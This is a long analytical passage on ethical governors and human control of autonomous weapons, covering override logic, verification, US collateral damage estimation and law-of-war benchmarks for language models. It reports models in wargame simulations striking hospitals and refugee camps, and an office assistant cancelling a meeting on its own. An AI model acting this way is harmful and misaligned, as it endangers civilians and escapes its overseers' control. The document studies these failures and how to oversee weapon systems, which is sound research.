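Before the mission, a third module, the *responsibility advisor*, makes the operator accept responsibility in writing. The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of the latest training, then picks a mission that a commander has already approved. The screen shows the obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator ticks a box for each obligation. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the training. Finally, the operator types their name to authorise the mission.

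Arkin and colleagues tested this with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for two missions, including the cemetery one. This tested only the display, and the researchers left it to later experiments to test whether seeing the warnings improves users' decisions. An operator who ticks the same boxes before every flight may well stop reading them.

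During the mission, the operator can override the governor in either direction:

| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | The weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | Off | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | On | The weapon cannot fire |

One person can stop an attack that the governor has permitted, without giving a reason, but it takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, to release an attack that it has blocked. The screen lists every rule the attack would break, and the operator has to acknowledge each one. The system then records the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he hoped the message to the lawyers would discourage soldiers from attacking illegally. After such an override, the robot counts as an extension of the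 soldier, who is responsible for what it does. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out overrides that release blocked attacks, so that the system can err only by not firing.

Taken literally, the table contains a dangerous fault, because the override reverses whatever the governor has decided. If an operator switches it on to stop a permitted attack, and civilians arrive a few seconds later, the governor withdraws its permission. With the override still on, the second row of the table applies and the weapon can fire. The rule requiring two people ought to prevent this, but a separate stop command that always takes priority would be safer. The weapon could then fire only if nobody has ordered a stop and either the governor permits it or two people release it.

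### What a proof can cover

Like any software, the governor's code may contain errors. Testing checks the program in some of the situations it might face. *Model checking* examines every state the program can reach to establish whether a stated property holds in all of them. This requires the number of states to be finite and small enough for a computer to search.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies the method to a consequence engine, a relative of the governor. In its example, a robot is heading for a goal while two people may walk into a hole. The engine simulates the result of each action open to the robot and keeps those least harmful to the people. In earlier physical trials, small robots played the people. When one "person" was in danger, the rescuing robot saved it every time. When two were in danger, it saved at least one of them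 in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

For the proof, the researchers replaced the physical world with a five-by-five grid, in which each person had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at each step. They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because in some positions the hole lies between the robot and the person. They did prove the narrower property that if the robot believes a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to that person, it will never come to believe that the person has fallen in.

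This property is about the robot's beliefs, meaning the information stored in its program. The simulator ensures that these beliefs are true on the grid, but outside the simulation a camera may fail to detect someone. The robot then doesn't believe that anyone is in danger, so the condition in the first half of the property isn't met and the property holds automatically. It would hold even if the camera's lens were covered and people fell into the hole.

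Dennis and Fisher describe a similar proof for ETHAN, a program that chooses between emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. Some of the plans would cause a collision or break the rules of the air. Model checking showed that the program chose a plan that broke an ethical principle only when every other available plan was worse. For a weapon, engineers might try to prove that the governor never permits an attack when its evidence indicates that a prohibition applies. Such a proof would rule out failures caused by rare combinations of rules and events, which testing could easily miss, but it would not establish that the evidence was reliable.

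Dennis and Fisher therefore propose separating the two jobs. Several "evidential reasoners" would each assess one aspect of the situation, such as safety or privacy, and an "arbiter" would apply the rules to their findings. Engineers could then verify the arbiter by proof and assess the accuracy of the reasoners separately.

### Perception, learning and speed

The most serious objection to the governor is that it depends on accurate perception. Arkin and colleagues assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately, while admitting in 2012 that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Yet the 2007 conclusions that Schneier reprinted do not include perception among the "daunting problems", which concern coding the rules, keeping behaviour within them, adapting after a violation and assigning responsibility.

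Their answer is a threshold of certainty below which the robot doesn't fire, though it can move to get a better view. They also expected robots with more sensors and data from many other sources to eventually identify targets better than people do. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but the threshold is only as reliable as the robot's estimate of its own certainty.

In the earlier truck example, the drone could be expected to classify one civilian truck as military along with the real one. The governor receives the same statement, "TargetDiscriminated", about both trucks. If an obligation requires attacks on military trucks and there is no protected site nearby, the governor permits both strikes. The damage estimate won't prevent the mistake either, because the software counts the civilian driver as an enemy soldier.

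The governor would likewise permit an attack on the bus that had switched from carrying troops to carrying residents, unless it received sensor data or a report about the passengers. It is therefore most useful when an attack would endanger something near the target, such as a hospital marked on the map, and offers much less protection when the weapon has misjudged the target itself.

A second objection is that the governor doesn't learn, so if it wrongly permits an attack, it will permit the same attack an hour later. Arkin and colleagues deliberately kept machine learning that nobody can inspect out of the ethical components, because an operator cannot fairly take responsibility for unpredictable behaviour. The design allows new prohibitions, but only between missions and with an explanation to the operator. This seems a reasonable compromise for a safety check.

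Every lethal action must also pass through a single gate. This bottleneck is also deliberate, since it requires a second check before each attack and gives engineers one component to verify. But the gate must stay shut if the governor crashes, which is dangerous when the weapon is defending a ship from a missile. The check also takes time, and Dennis and Fisher observe that ethical reasoning by machines often has to be both complex and fast. An aircraft circling over a convoy has time to compare dozens of release points, but the check must be much faster for a ship's gun with a few seconds to react.

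The governor's permission also doesn't remain valid for long. Once a bomb has left the aircraft, the governor can do nothing about a bus that drives into the blast area, unless the bomb can still steer away or disarm itself. Runtime monitors, which detect when a system crosses a limit during operation, may help then, but only if the weapon can still take a safe action.

### Governors around learned systems

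Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use his design. "You have to ask them", he told Hyman, adding that researchers hand in such projects and hear little or nothing back.

His group built the governor for a robot whose behaviour people had programmed. In a newer weapon, the proposed attack might come from a neural network, or from a language model that turns a commander's instructions into a plan. The governor could be used in the same place, because it checks the proposal, not the reasoning behind it. The model would have to put its proposal in a fixed form, with a target, a weapon and a release point, since a logical formula cannot be applied to a paragraph of prose. The model must also be unable to change the rules, raise the necessity level or fire the weapon by another route.

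The evidence the governor uses needs the same protection. If one model both generates the proposed strike and supplies the finding that no hospital is nearby, the governor is only checking whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other. Separate sensors and maps would make the check more independent, but if a learned system interprets the sensor data, engineers still have to measure how often it is wrong and in which conditions.

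In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). It aimed to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready autonomous systems are to handle it, not to build a weapon or a governor. A benchmark based on Arkin's funeral scenario could test how often the governor still blocked the strike when evaluators moved the mourners into a field, blurred the camera image or left the cemetery off the map.

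## Which legal and ethical judgments can be written as rules

A governor can enforce a legal rule only if someone has translated the rule into conditions that software can evaluate as true or false. This is easy when the rule depends on a measurement. It is harder when the rule requires interpreting what a person is doing, and hardest for proportionality, which compares civilian lives with a military advantage.

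| Question | What software can measure or estimate | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target inside the permitted area? | Its position and the likely error | Whether the area was a sensible choice |
| Is it a radar of a listed type? | Frequency, pulse pattern, direction | Whose radar it is |
| Has this soldier surrendered? | Posture, movement, a dropped weapon | Whether he clearly means to give up |
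| Is he too badly wounded to fight? | Movement, body heat | Whether he can still defend himself |
| Is this civilian taking a direct part in the fighting? | Location, objects carried | The purpose of the act and its link to the harm |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Expected deaths and damage | What the advantage is worth and how much harm it can justify |

### Measurement and interpretation

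Judgments about positions and radar types suit software because people agree on which answers are correct. Engineers can fly a drone past radars of known types, count its mistakes and publish an error rate, which may be high.

Surrender looks almost as simple on paper. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend himself. The protection lasts as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A programmer could write this in one line:

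protected = (captured OR surrendering OR incapacitated) AND no hostile act AND no escape attempt

The rule's logic is correct, but its terms are hard to apply. A wounded man crawling through long grass may be looking for a medic or for his rifle. A developer could train a classifier on thousands of video clips, but people would first have to label each clip. Where military lawyers disagree about a clip, there is no correct label to learn, and the classifier's measured accuracy is only how often it agrees with whoever did the labelling.

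Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting depends even less on what a camera can see. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, which not every government accepts in full, the act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. Software could use the truck's location as a clue, but it would also need information about where the ammunition was going and why.

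One way around these difficulties is to code a rule stricter than the law. An autonomous weapon could hold its fire against anyone who is lying down or not visibly armed, so it would never have to determine whether that person had surrendered. This would leave many lawful targets unharmed, and enemy soldiers would soon learn to lie down to avoid being shot. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of attempts to program ethics into machines, Nallur (2020) finds such constraints attractive because, if the software satisfies one, it is mathematically certain that the forbidden state will never occur. But a designer has to choose the rules in advance, and Nallur doubts that they can handle situations the designer never imagined.

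The law might also change to suit autonomous weapons. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2026), a book chapter, concludes that AI is driving changes in targeting law and is likely to make some elements of it more objective. For instance, states could agree on a surrender signal that every sensor recognises. That would help soldiers who knew the signal and could send it, but a soldier who could only raise his hands might be worse off than he is now.

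### Proportionality and the American damage estimate

Suppose two radars could be attacked, and each attack is expected to kill three civilians. One radar covers the route of tonight's air raid and the other guards an empty depot. The first attack may be lawful and the second unlawful. To tell them apart, a program would need a number for the military advantage of each attack and a formula for weighing that number against civilian lives, and no treaty supplies either. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, and two reasonable commanders may disagree. Nallur wrote in 2020 that no known ethical governor could make this assessment.

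The American armed forces have nevertheless reduced much of the problem to calculation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five levels of analysis. An analyst must first confirm that the target has been positively identified and is a valid military target, or the process stops.

The analyst then draws a *collateral hazard area* around the target. Its size depends on a radius that combines the reach of the warhead's effects with the likely error in where it will land. If the analyst finds no civilians or protected objects inside the area, the estimate is "low" and the attack may go ahead under that level's restrictions. Otherwise the estimate is "high", and the analyst moves to the next level. Each level imposes more restrictions on the weapon and how it is used, to shrink the area.

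At level 1, a single radius covers nearly every non-nuclear weapon in the American arsenal. Level 2 covers guided munitions in general, and level 3 is more specific to the weapon and its fuze. On all three levels, the radius is the distance beyond which an unprotected person standing on open ground in a summer uniform has less than a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds. Level 4 applies to buildings, and its threshold is structural damage of less than 1 per cent from the blast. Level 4 generally requires the warhead to explode inside the target or underground, so that walls or soil absorb the fragments.

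The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of two errors, one in where the bomb lands and one in the target's recorded position. In a hypothetical case where 90 per cent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and the target's true position is within 8 metres of the recorded one 90 per cent of the time, the total error is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres. A weapon's computer could do all of this faster than an analyst.

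At level 5, the analyst estimates casualties using population-density tables. Some inputs are little better than guesses. For example, if nobody has been able to observe how a tent is used, the analyst enters the density of poor rural housing. Under the 2015 instruction, the analyst then compares the estimate with a cut-off, a number of civilian casualties set by the rules of engagement for that operation. If the estimate is above the cut-off, a higher level of command decides whether to attack.

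According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the newspaper that such a cut-off was critical because it forced discussion of how many civilian casualties were acceptable. The five levels remain, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) covers them in five days, introducing automated software only after the exams.

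The 2015 instruction reduces the method to five questions, the last of which is whether the harm is "excessive in relation to the expected military advantage gained". The method has no table for answering this question and no step that calculates the advantage. The analyst estimates the harm, and the commander has to weigh it against the advantage. In Arkin's governor, the user's rating of military necessity took the place of the missing calculation.

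The estimate of harm is also incomplete. The method leaves out people whose presence nobody could reasonably predict, such as passing drivers or pedestrians. It also leaves out weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, such as those of stored ammunition. According to a footnote in the instruction, most incidents of collateral damage come from misidentifying the target, and calculating a radius can't correct that error.

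An autonomous weapon could still use the method in a restricted way. If it attacked only on a "low" estimate at the first four levels, it would never have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, because it would reject every attack with a known civilian object in the hazard area. This rule, too, is stricter than the law, and it would prevent attacks on many tanks parked beside empty houses. But it would not protect a bus that stopped next to a radar, because the estimate omits passing traffic. The weapon would also need sensors that can detect buses and a rule to hold fire when they detect one.

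### What undecidability proves

Perhaps some moral choices are beyond any computer, however good its sensors. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue this with four versions of the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about a runaway tram:

1. The trolley is heading for a group of children. You can divert it, but then it will hit workmen on another track. Neither choice is right.
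2. The trolley is heading for an empty track, but a notorious villainess stands at the switch, ready to send it towards the workmen. You can stop her only by shooting her. She is about to change her mind, so the shot would be needless, but you cannot know that.
3. She is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted solid. Shooting her would again be needless, and you do not know about the rust.
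4. She has built an automatic controller for the switch and hands over its source code. A robot must detain her if the code could ever send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and must release her if it could not.

In the fourth case, the robot has all the information, nothing happens by chance, and exactly one choice is right, but no program can make the right choice for every controller she might build.

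The proof starts from the *halting problem*, the problem of writing one program that can determine, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could build a contrary program that takes in the code of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program stops when it receives its own code. If the checker's answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When the contrary program receives its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker was supposed to be right about every program, so it cannot exist.

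The villainess can take some program B and write a controller that runs B for *n* steps when it receives an input *n* digits long. If B stops within those steps, the controller sends the trolley at the workmen. Otherwise, it does nothing harmful. The controller always finishes quickly, but a dangerous input exists only if B eventually stops. A robot that could vet every possible controller could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

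Englert and colleagues also give a military version, in which terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving cars travelling in convoys. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the code and must use deadly force if and only if it is malicious.

The mathematics is sound, but it restricts real weapons much less than the title suggests. It concerns all possible programs with inputs of any length, and the paper concedes that the cases where a machine must fail may be rare and contrived. A drone that hunts radars compares a signal with a short list and never has to analyse an unknown program. Even for the controller, a computer could in principle test every input up to a fixed length, though time would be the obstacle. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs of 100 binary digits, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

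The theorem also does not determine which kind of mistake the machine makes. A drone could run the convoy's software on one input after another and attack only if it found one that set off the malicious code. It would test innocent software forever and might find a malicious input too late, but it would never destroy an innocent convoy, which is the worse mistake for a weapon to make.

The result does not favour human soldiers either. People and machines both fail in the first three cases, and the paper makes no claim about how a person would do in the fourth. Nobody has shown that a human guard could vet every possible program. The third case is much closer to the mistakes that real weapons make. Like the rusted switch, the bus's return to carrying residents is a fact that would change the decision if anyone knew it.

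The paper's practical advice is sounder than its main claim. Englert and colleagues would require manufacturers to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Undecidability does not prevent this, because a manufacturer can write its program in a way that makes a proof possible, whereas the robot has to judge whatever the villainess gives it. Englert and colleagues would prefer that nobody develop such weapons at all, and they worry that a government might excuse an unlawful strike as "provably unavoidable". That would misuse the theorem, which shows that some failure must exist among infinitely many cases, not that any particular strike was unavoidable.

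### Language models and the law of war

Large language models are another option. They learn from legal texts and examples how people apply a rule, so nobody has to write it as a formula. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and the results get worse as the task gets closer to choosing a target.

Refusing an openly illegal request is the easiest task. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts designed to draw out violations, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. It cites the results as evidence that leading models can recognise and reject openly illegal requests. The quality of the refusals varied, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at explaining its refusals, with a rate of 80 per cent.

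Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, tested how well 21 AI models know the rules in American military doctrine. They used three AI models to turn passages of doctrine into 519 multiple-choice questions, which they checked by hand. Average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent, while guessing among three options would score about 33 per cent. Even strong models scored lower on questions about moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

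A high score here does not mean that a model can judge proportionality. One sample question describes an attack that would bring a significant advantage and probably cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct option is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this option by recognising the rule, without determining whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

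*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The models had to recommend a course of action in situations that included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of the situations where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent, and Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, in 31.0 per cent. Compressing the small model to 4 bits per weight, which saves memory, lowered its score to 7.5 per cent, and it still took 17 seconds on average to reach a decision.

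Most violations happened because the model failed to identify that a constraint applied. Arkin's governor likewise cannot protect a clinic that is missing from its data. Disproportionate force accounted for the largest share of violations, at 38 per cent, though that figure depends partly on how often the scenarios raised the issue. Refusals did not reliably indicate legal understanding. All three closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused comparable scenarios from the former Soviet Union.

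The scoring shows how hard it is to test proportionality. Three military law experts broke the principle down into a checklist, and three language models applied it and voted. These three models were also among those being tested. A score of 92 per cent therefore means that at least two of the three models usually rated the answer as consistent with the experts' checklist, and other experts might have written a different checklist.

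*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models in 90 simulations of an air crisis involving six fictional countries. In each simulation, one model played all six countries. Over 14 turns, each country chose up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which included strikes on airbases, missile sites, a refugee camp and a hospital. Gemini-2.5 attacked a civilian target in 5 of its 30 simulations, GPT-4o in about a third of its simulations, and LLaMA-3.1 in 20 of 30. The average casualty value of strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

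Errors of perception cannot explain these attacks, because the menu labelled the hospital as a hospital. Newer models have replaced all three, and a model that plays a whole government in a game may behave differently from one that advises a targeting officer. But the simulations showed a drift towards harsher choices as a crisis went on, which a quiz would miss.

*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) argues that such tests reveal little about use in war, and that evaluators should test the model together with its data and screens, the people using it, the chain of command and the pace of work. It cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. A model that scores 92 per cent is safer when a lawyer reads every answer than when a soldier has 20 seconds to check one.

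### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Arkin claims that robots could eventually break the law of war less often than people do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait, and even take fire, before treating someone as hostile. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It could also record what the soldiers beside it do and report their crimes. Undecidability doesn't refute this claim, because a machine that must fail in some cases may still fail less often than human soldiers do.

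Part of the advantage, however, comes from taking the soldier out of danger. A remotely operated drone does that too, so its operator can also wait before firing. Autonomy further removes the effects of the operator's anger, boredom and fatigue. This matters, but it is a smaller gain than one would expect from comparing an autonomous weapon with an infantryman.

Emotion is only one cause of unlawful or mistaken attacks. If most collateral damage comes from misidentification, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction records, a machine without emotions improves matters only if it also identifies targets better. Fear does cause some of those mistakes, but a machine can still mistake a civilian truck for a military one. A software error can also endanger more people than one enraged soldier can, because a fault in a target profile is present in every weapon that uses the profile.

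No one appears to have published a comparison of how often soldiers and machines break the rules under comparable conditions. A fair test would give both the same missions, information and rules, with similar numbers of civilians nearby, and count the violations per attack. A naval gun's good record against missiles doesn't show how a machine would perform at checkpoints, in house searches or with prisoners, where soldiers commit many of their worst crimes.

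The closest large-scale evidence comes from AI that suggests targets to people. Shoker and Dorsey call the public evidence that such systems reduce civilian casualties poor and contested. In the war with Iran in 2026, American forces used AI to help strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and the monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran over the first 40 days. These figures undercut promises of clean, precise war, but they do not show whether AI raised or lowered the number of civilian deaths, since nobody knows how many civilians would have died if people had picked the targets unaided. The Pentagon also reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, but testing Arkin's claim requires a measure of accuracy, not speed.

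For now, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis. It is most plausible for narrow tasks with clear targets, but soldiers' emotions cause the least trouble in those tasks.

### Dignity and human agency

Some people would object to letting a machine kill even if it passed every test and never attacked anyone the law protects. Pope Leo XIV warned in May 2026 that delegating decisions over the use of force to machines undermines the basis on which any war could be justified, according to the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026).

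The campaign group Article 36 objects to profiles of people on similar grounds, because a match with a stored pattern is not a reason to kill anyone. Even when a conscientious soldier would have reached the same result, the machine has killed someone whom nobody considered as a person. Better accuracy cannot remove this wrong, because it lies in how the person came to be killed.

Human agency also matters because the law permits killing that a decent soldier may not want to do. George Orwell recalled that, while fighting in the Spanish Civil War, he did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. The shot would have been lawful, and a machine that followed the law perfectly would have taken it unless someone had anticipated such a case and written a rule against firing.

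Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that artillery crews rarely consider their victims as individuals either, and that few people think killing someone with a shell is more respectful than killing them with a drone. They can also point out that if human soldiers would kill ten more civilians than a more accurate machine, those ten have dignity too, and that it would be hard to explain to their families why a person's judgment was worth their deaths.

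This last reply seems to me the strongest, but it works only if the machine is more accurate, which nobody has shown. The dignity objection applies fully to a drone that searches for human shapes, but hardly at all to a gun that shoots down missiles. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog article similarly calls for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest.

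## Handing a decision to the machine under stated conditions

A governor checks the attacks a machine proposes, but someone must first allow the machine to attack on its own. Under conditional transfer, that permission applies only while stated conditions hold.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why armed forces want machines that can act without an operator: the radio link may fail, events may move too fast for people, and there may be more machines than operators. The first two conditions are often temporary, because jamming eventually stops and most days at sea pass without a missile attack. Permanently transferring the decision to the machine would also take it away from people when there is no jamming or attack.

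### How the decision changes hands

Four conditions commonly trigger the transfer of a decision to the machine: too little time for a person to react, a lost radio link, a target on a permitted list, and a defensive mode that a commander has declared. Only the declared mode requires a person to act, though that person also has to remember to cancel it. The machine can detect a shortage of time fairly reliably, since it needs only the object's distance and speed. Relying on a list of permitted targets is riskier because the machine can mistake a similar-looking object for a listed one.

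A lost link is a poor condition for handing over the decision because the enemy can cause it. If a drone is allowed to choose its own targets whenever it loses contact, an enemy can transfer that decision from the operator to the drone by jamming the link.

Combining triggers makes a transfer rarer. The earlier example of a ship's gun combined a time limit with a check for civil aircraft. With a declared mode added, the scheme looks like this:

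| State | Who decides whether to fire | What the gun may do | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The crew | Track objects and recommend targets | The captain declares the defensive mode: go to Ready |
| Ready | The crew | Track objects and recommend targets | A missile is less than 15 seconds away and no civil aircraft is in range: go to Automatic. The captain cancels the mode: go to Manual |
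| Automatic | The program | Fire at missiles inside the 15-second limit and at nothing else | No such missile remains: go to Ready. A civil aircraft comes into range or someone orders a stop: go to Hold |
| Hold | Nobody | Track objects only | An officer confirms that the crew has taken over: go to Manual |

The Hold state exists to give people time to take a decision back. *Teaming up with information agents* (2021), which is about intelligence-gathering software, puts a handover phase between manual and autonomous work. Even while the machine works alone, the person has to pay it some attention to be ready to take over. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a self-driving car that suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic, and the driver is blamed for a crash he had no real chance to prevent. A gun that returned the decision to its crew three seconds before a missile hit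 would put them in the same position.

But Hold is dangerous too. If an airliner comes into range while a missile is eight seconds away, the gun stops firing and the missile may hit the ship. Another designer might let the gun keep firing in directions away from the airliner. Whoever writes the table has to decide in advance how much to risk the lives of people on the airliner to protect those on the ship.

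Van Diggelen and colleagues call decisions made in advance *prior control* and decisions made as events unfold *realtime control*. Prior control gives people more time to think, while realtime control lets them use more recent information. Setting the conditions in the table is prior control, and giving the order to stop is realtime control.

They also ask when a machine merely carries out a human decision and when it makes one. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made before launch. Harder cases are a naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship, and an unmanned boat with orders to "neutralize" any contact it classifies as a threat. They place these weapons on a spectrum, with no clear boundary, according to how much freedom the machine has to interpret its orders. A gun that may fire at "a missile less than fifteen seconds away" is closer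 to the torpedo, while one that may fire at "a threat" is closer to the boat.

### How long to wait for an answer

A time limit raises the question of how long the machine should wait for a person. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe worked out a rule for this in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). Adjustable autonomy is the study of machines that vary how much they decide for themselves. The three tested their ideas on office software at the University of Southern California, where each researcher had an assistant program called Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations.

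In the first version, Friday learned from its user which decisions to leave to them, then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in meeting rooms. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. One user's Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the user hadn't answered in time. Another user's Friday put off a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

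The fixed limit failed because it took no account of what a mistake would cost. Scerri and colleagues therefore gave each decision maker an expected quality, which combines the chance of each outcome with its cost or benefit, and they gave delay a cost of its own. In a simplified form that looks one step ahead, the machine should keep waiting while:

chance of an answer × (value of the person's decision − value of the machine's decision) > added cost of delay

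Suppose a ship's radar picks up something that may be a missile. On an invented scale, the crew's decision scores 95 points on average, because they can check flight plans and call the object by radio, and the program's decision scores 80. The crew has a 50 per cent chance of answering in each five-second period. Waiting another five seconds therefore adds an expected 0.5 × (95 − 80) = 7.5 points, but the loss from delay grows faster and faster as the object approaches.

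| Time already waited | Expected gain from 5 more seconds | Added cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 7.5 | 2 | Wait |
| 5 seconds | 7.5 | 4 | Wait |
| 10 seconds | 7.5 | 14 | The program decides |

The best plan is to give the crew ten seconds. If answers arrive at the end of each five-second step, this plan averages 0.5 × (95 − 2) + 0.25 × (95 − 6) + 0.25 × (80 − 6) = 87.25 points, compared with 80 if the program decides at once.

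If jamming cuts the chance of an answer to 10 per cent, the expected gain from waiting falls to 1.5 points. This is less than the initial loss of 2 points from waiting, so the program should decide immediately. The rule has the same weakness as a lost-link trigger, because an enemy who blocks the crew's answers makes the machine take over sooner.

A program that makes worse decisions has to wait longer before taking over. If its decision were worth only 20 points, each wait would bring an expected gain of 37.5 points, and the crew would get at least fifteen seconds. But if waiting another five seconds would then lose 40 points, even this program would take over. The rule only compares the program's decision with further delay, so a machine can be given the decision even if it decides badly.

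Scerri and colleagues also showed that the machine should leave the decision with a person indefinitely if the harm from delay doesn't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays the same. In the example, this would happen if 4 points were lost every five seconds. These conditions often hold for a drone circling over a valley in search of trucks, since each extra minute uses a little fuel. The rule therefore supports transferring the decision much better for a gun defending a ship than for a drone searching for targets. The harm from delay would rise steeply for the drone too if a truck may escape, but losing one truck is rarely as bad as losing a ship.

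The machine may also be able to delay the decision. Friday could postpone a meeting, and a drone could fly another circuit before asking again. Scerri and colleagues found that a postponement is most useful when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high. The extra time achieves little if the operator is unlikely to answer at all, and it is unnecessary if he is about to answer anyway.

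For a weapon, the hardest part is choosing the points, because someone has to score the lives on an airliner and the lives on a ship on the same scale. Scerri and colleagues let users add safety constraints that could forbid an action or force the program to refer the decision to a person, whatever the calculation recommended. A navy could forbid its program to fire at any object that identifies itself as a civil aircraft. Because the rule only determines when to stop waiting for an answer, the navy could also make "do not fire" the default when time runs out.

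The same questions now arise for AI agents that use software tools on someone's behalf. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using transfer rules to govern when such agents act, ask for information or authorisation, and return control. These rules must account for, among other things, whether an action can be reversed. An attack that kills someone cannot be reversed, which is a reason to weigh the harm of a wrong shot very heavily.

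### Levels of human control

Under the waiting rule, either a person or a machine might make any decision. Two proposals from members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, instead start with the question of which decisions people must keep. Sharkey (2018) set out five levels of control in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. Amoroso and Tamburrini adopted them with small changes in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, but judged levels 3 and 4 differently.

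| Level | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person considers a target and starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | A program picks the target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Allowed for planned targets, or where there are no civilians |
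| 4 | A program picks the target and attacks unless a person stops it | Unacceptable | Allowed for purely defensive weapons |
| 5 | A program picks the target and attacks by itself | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's case against levels 3 and 4 comes from psychology. People reason slowly and carefully when they have time, but under pressure they rely on quick, automatic judgments, which lead them to suppress doubt, accept suggestions and ignore missing evidence. For example, they might judge a man firing a rifle to be hostile without looking around and noticing the wolf attacking his goats. Sharkey cites an experiment in which Mary Cummings tested a display for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. At level 4, the attack also goes ahead if the operator does nothing,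 which Sharkey thinks undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

Amoroso and Tamburrini agree that people must be able to prevent unlawful attacks, answer for what happens, and make the decisions that affect human lives. But they think that one level for every weapon would ban some systems whose lawfulness nobody has disputed, such as Phalanx and Iron Dome. They propose levels 1 and 2 as the default, with exceptions for listed weapons and uses. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the later version of their argument, gives a sample exception. In shortened form, it reads:

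```
IF   the weapon only defends against objects such as missiles
AND  it works in a sufficiently structured setting
THEN people must supervise its choice of targets
     and be able to override it
```

A weapon that can loiter, learn or coordinate with a swarm is harder to predict, which counts in favour of more human control. Governments would have to agree on each exception, and any government that wanted one would have to notify the others and justify it.

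Level 3 is enough for a planned target, which people have already chosen, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It may also be enough for attacks on soldiers or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas, a desert or the strip that the Korean robot sentry guards.

In one mode, the British Brimstone missile searches for targets inside a box that the operator has drawn. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but would not add it to the exceptions, because the missile chooses the vehicle. By contrast, if an operator orders a salvo of missiles to destroy one particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, they treat this as level 1. An earlier version of Brimstone had only the search mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification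 that let a person pick the target with a laser.

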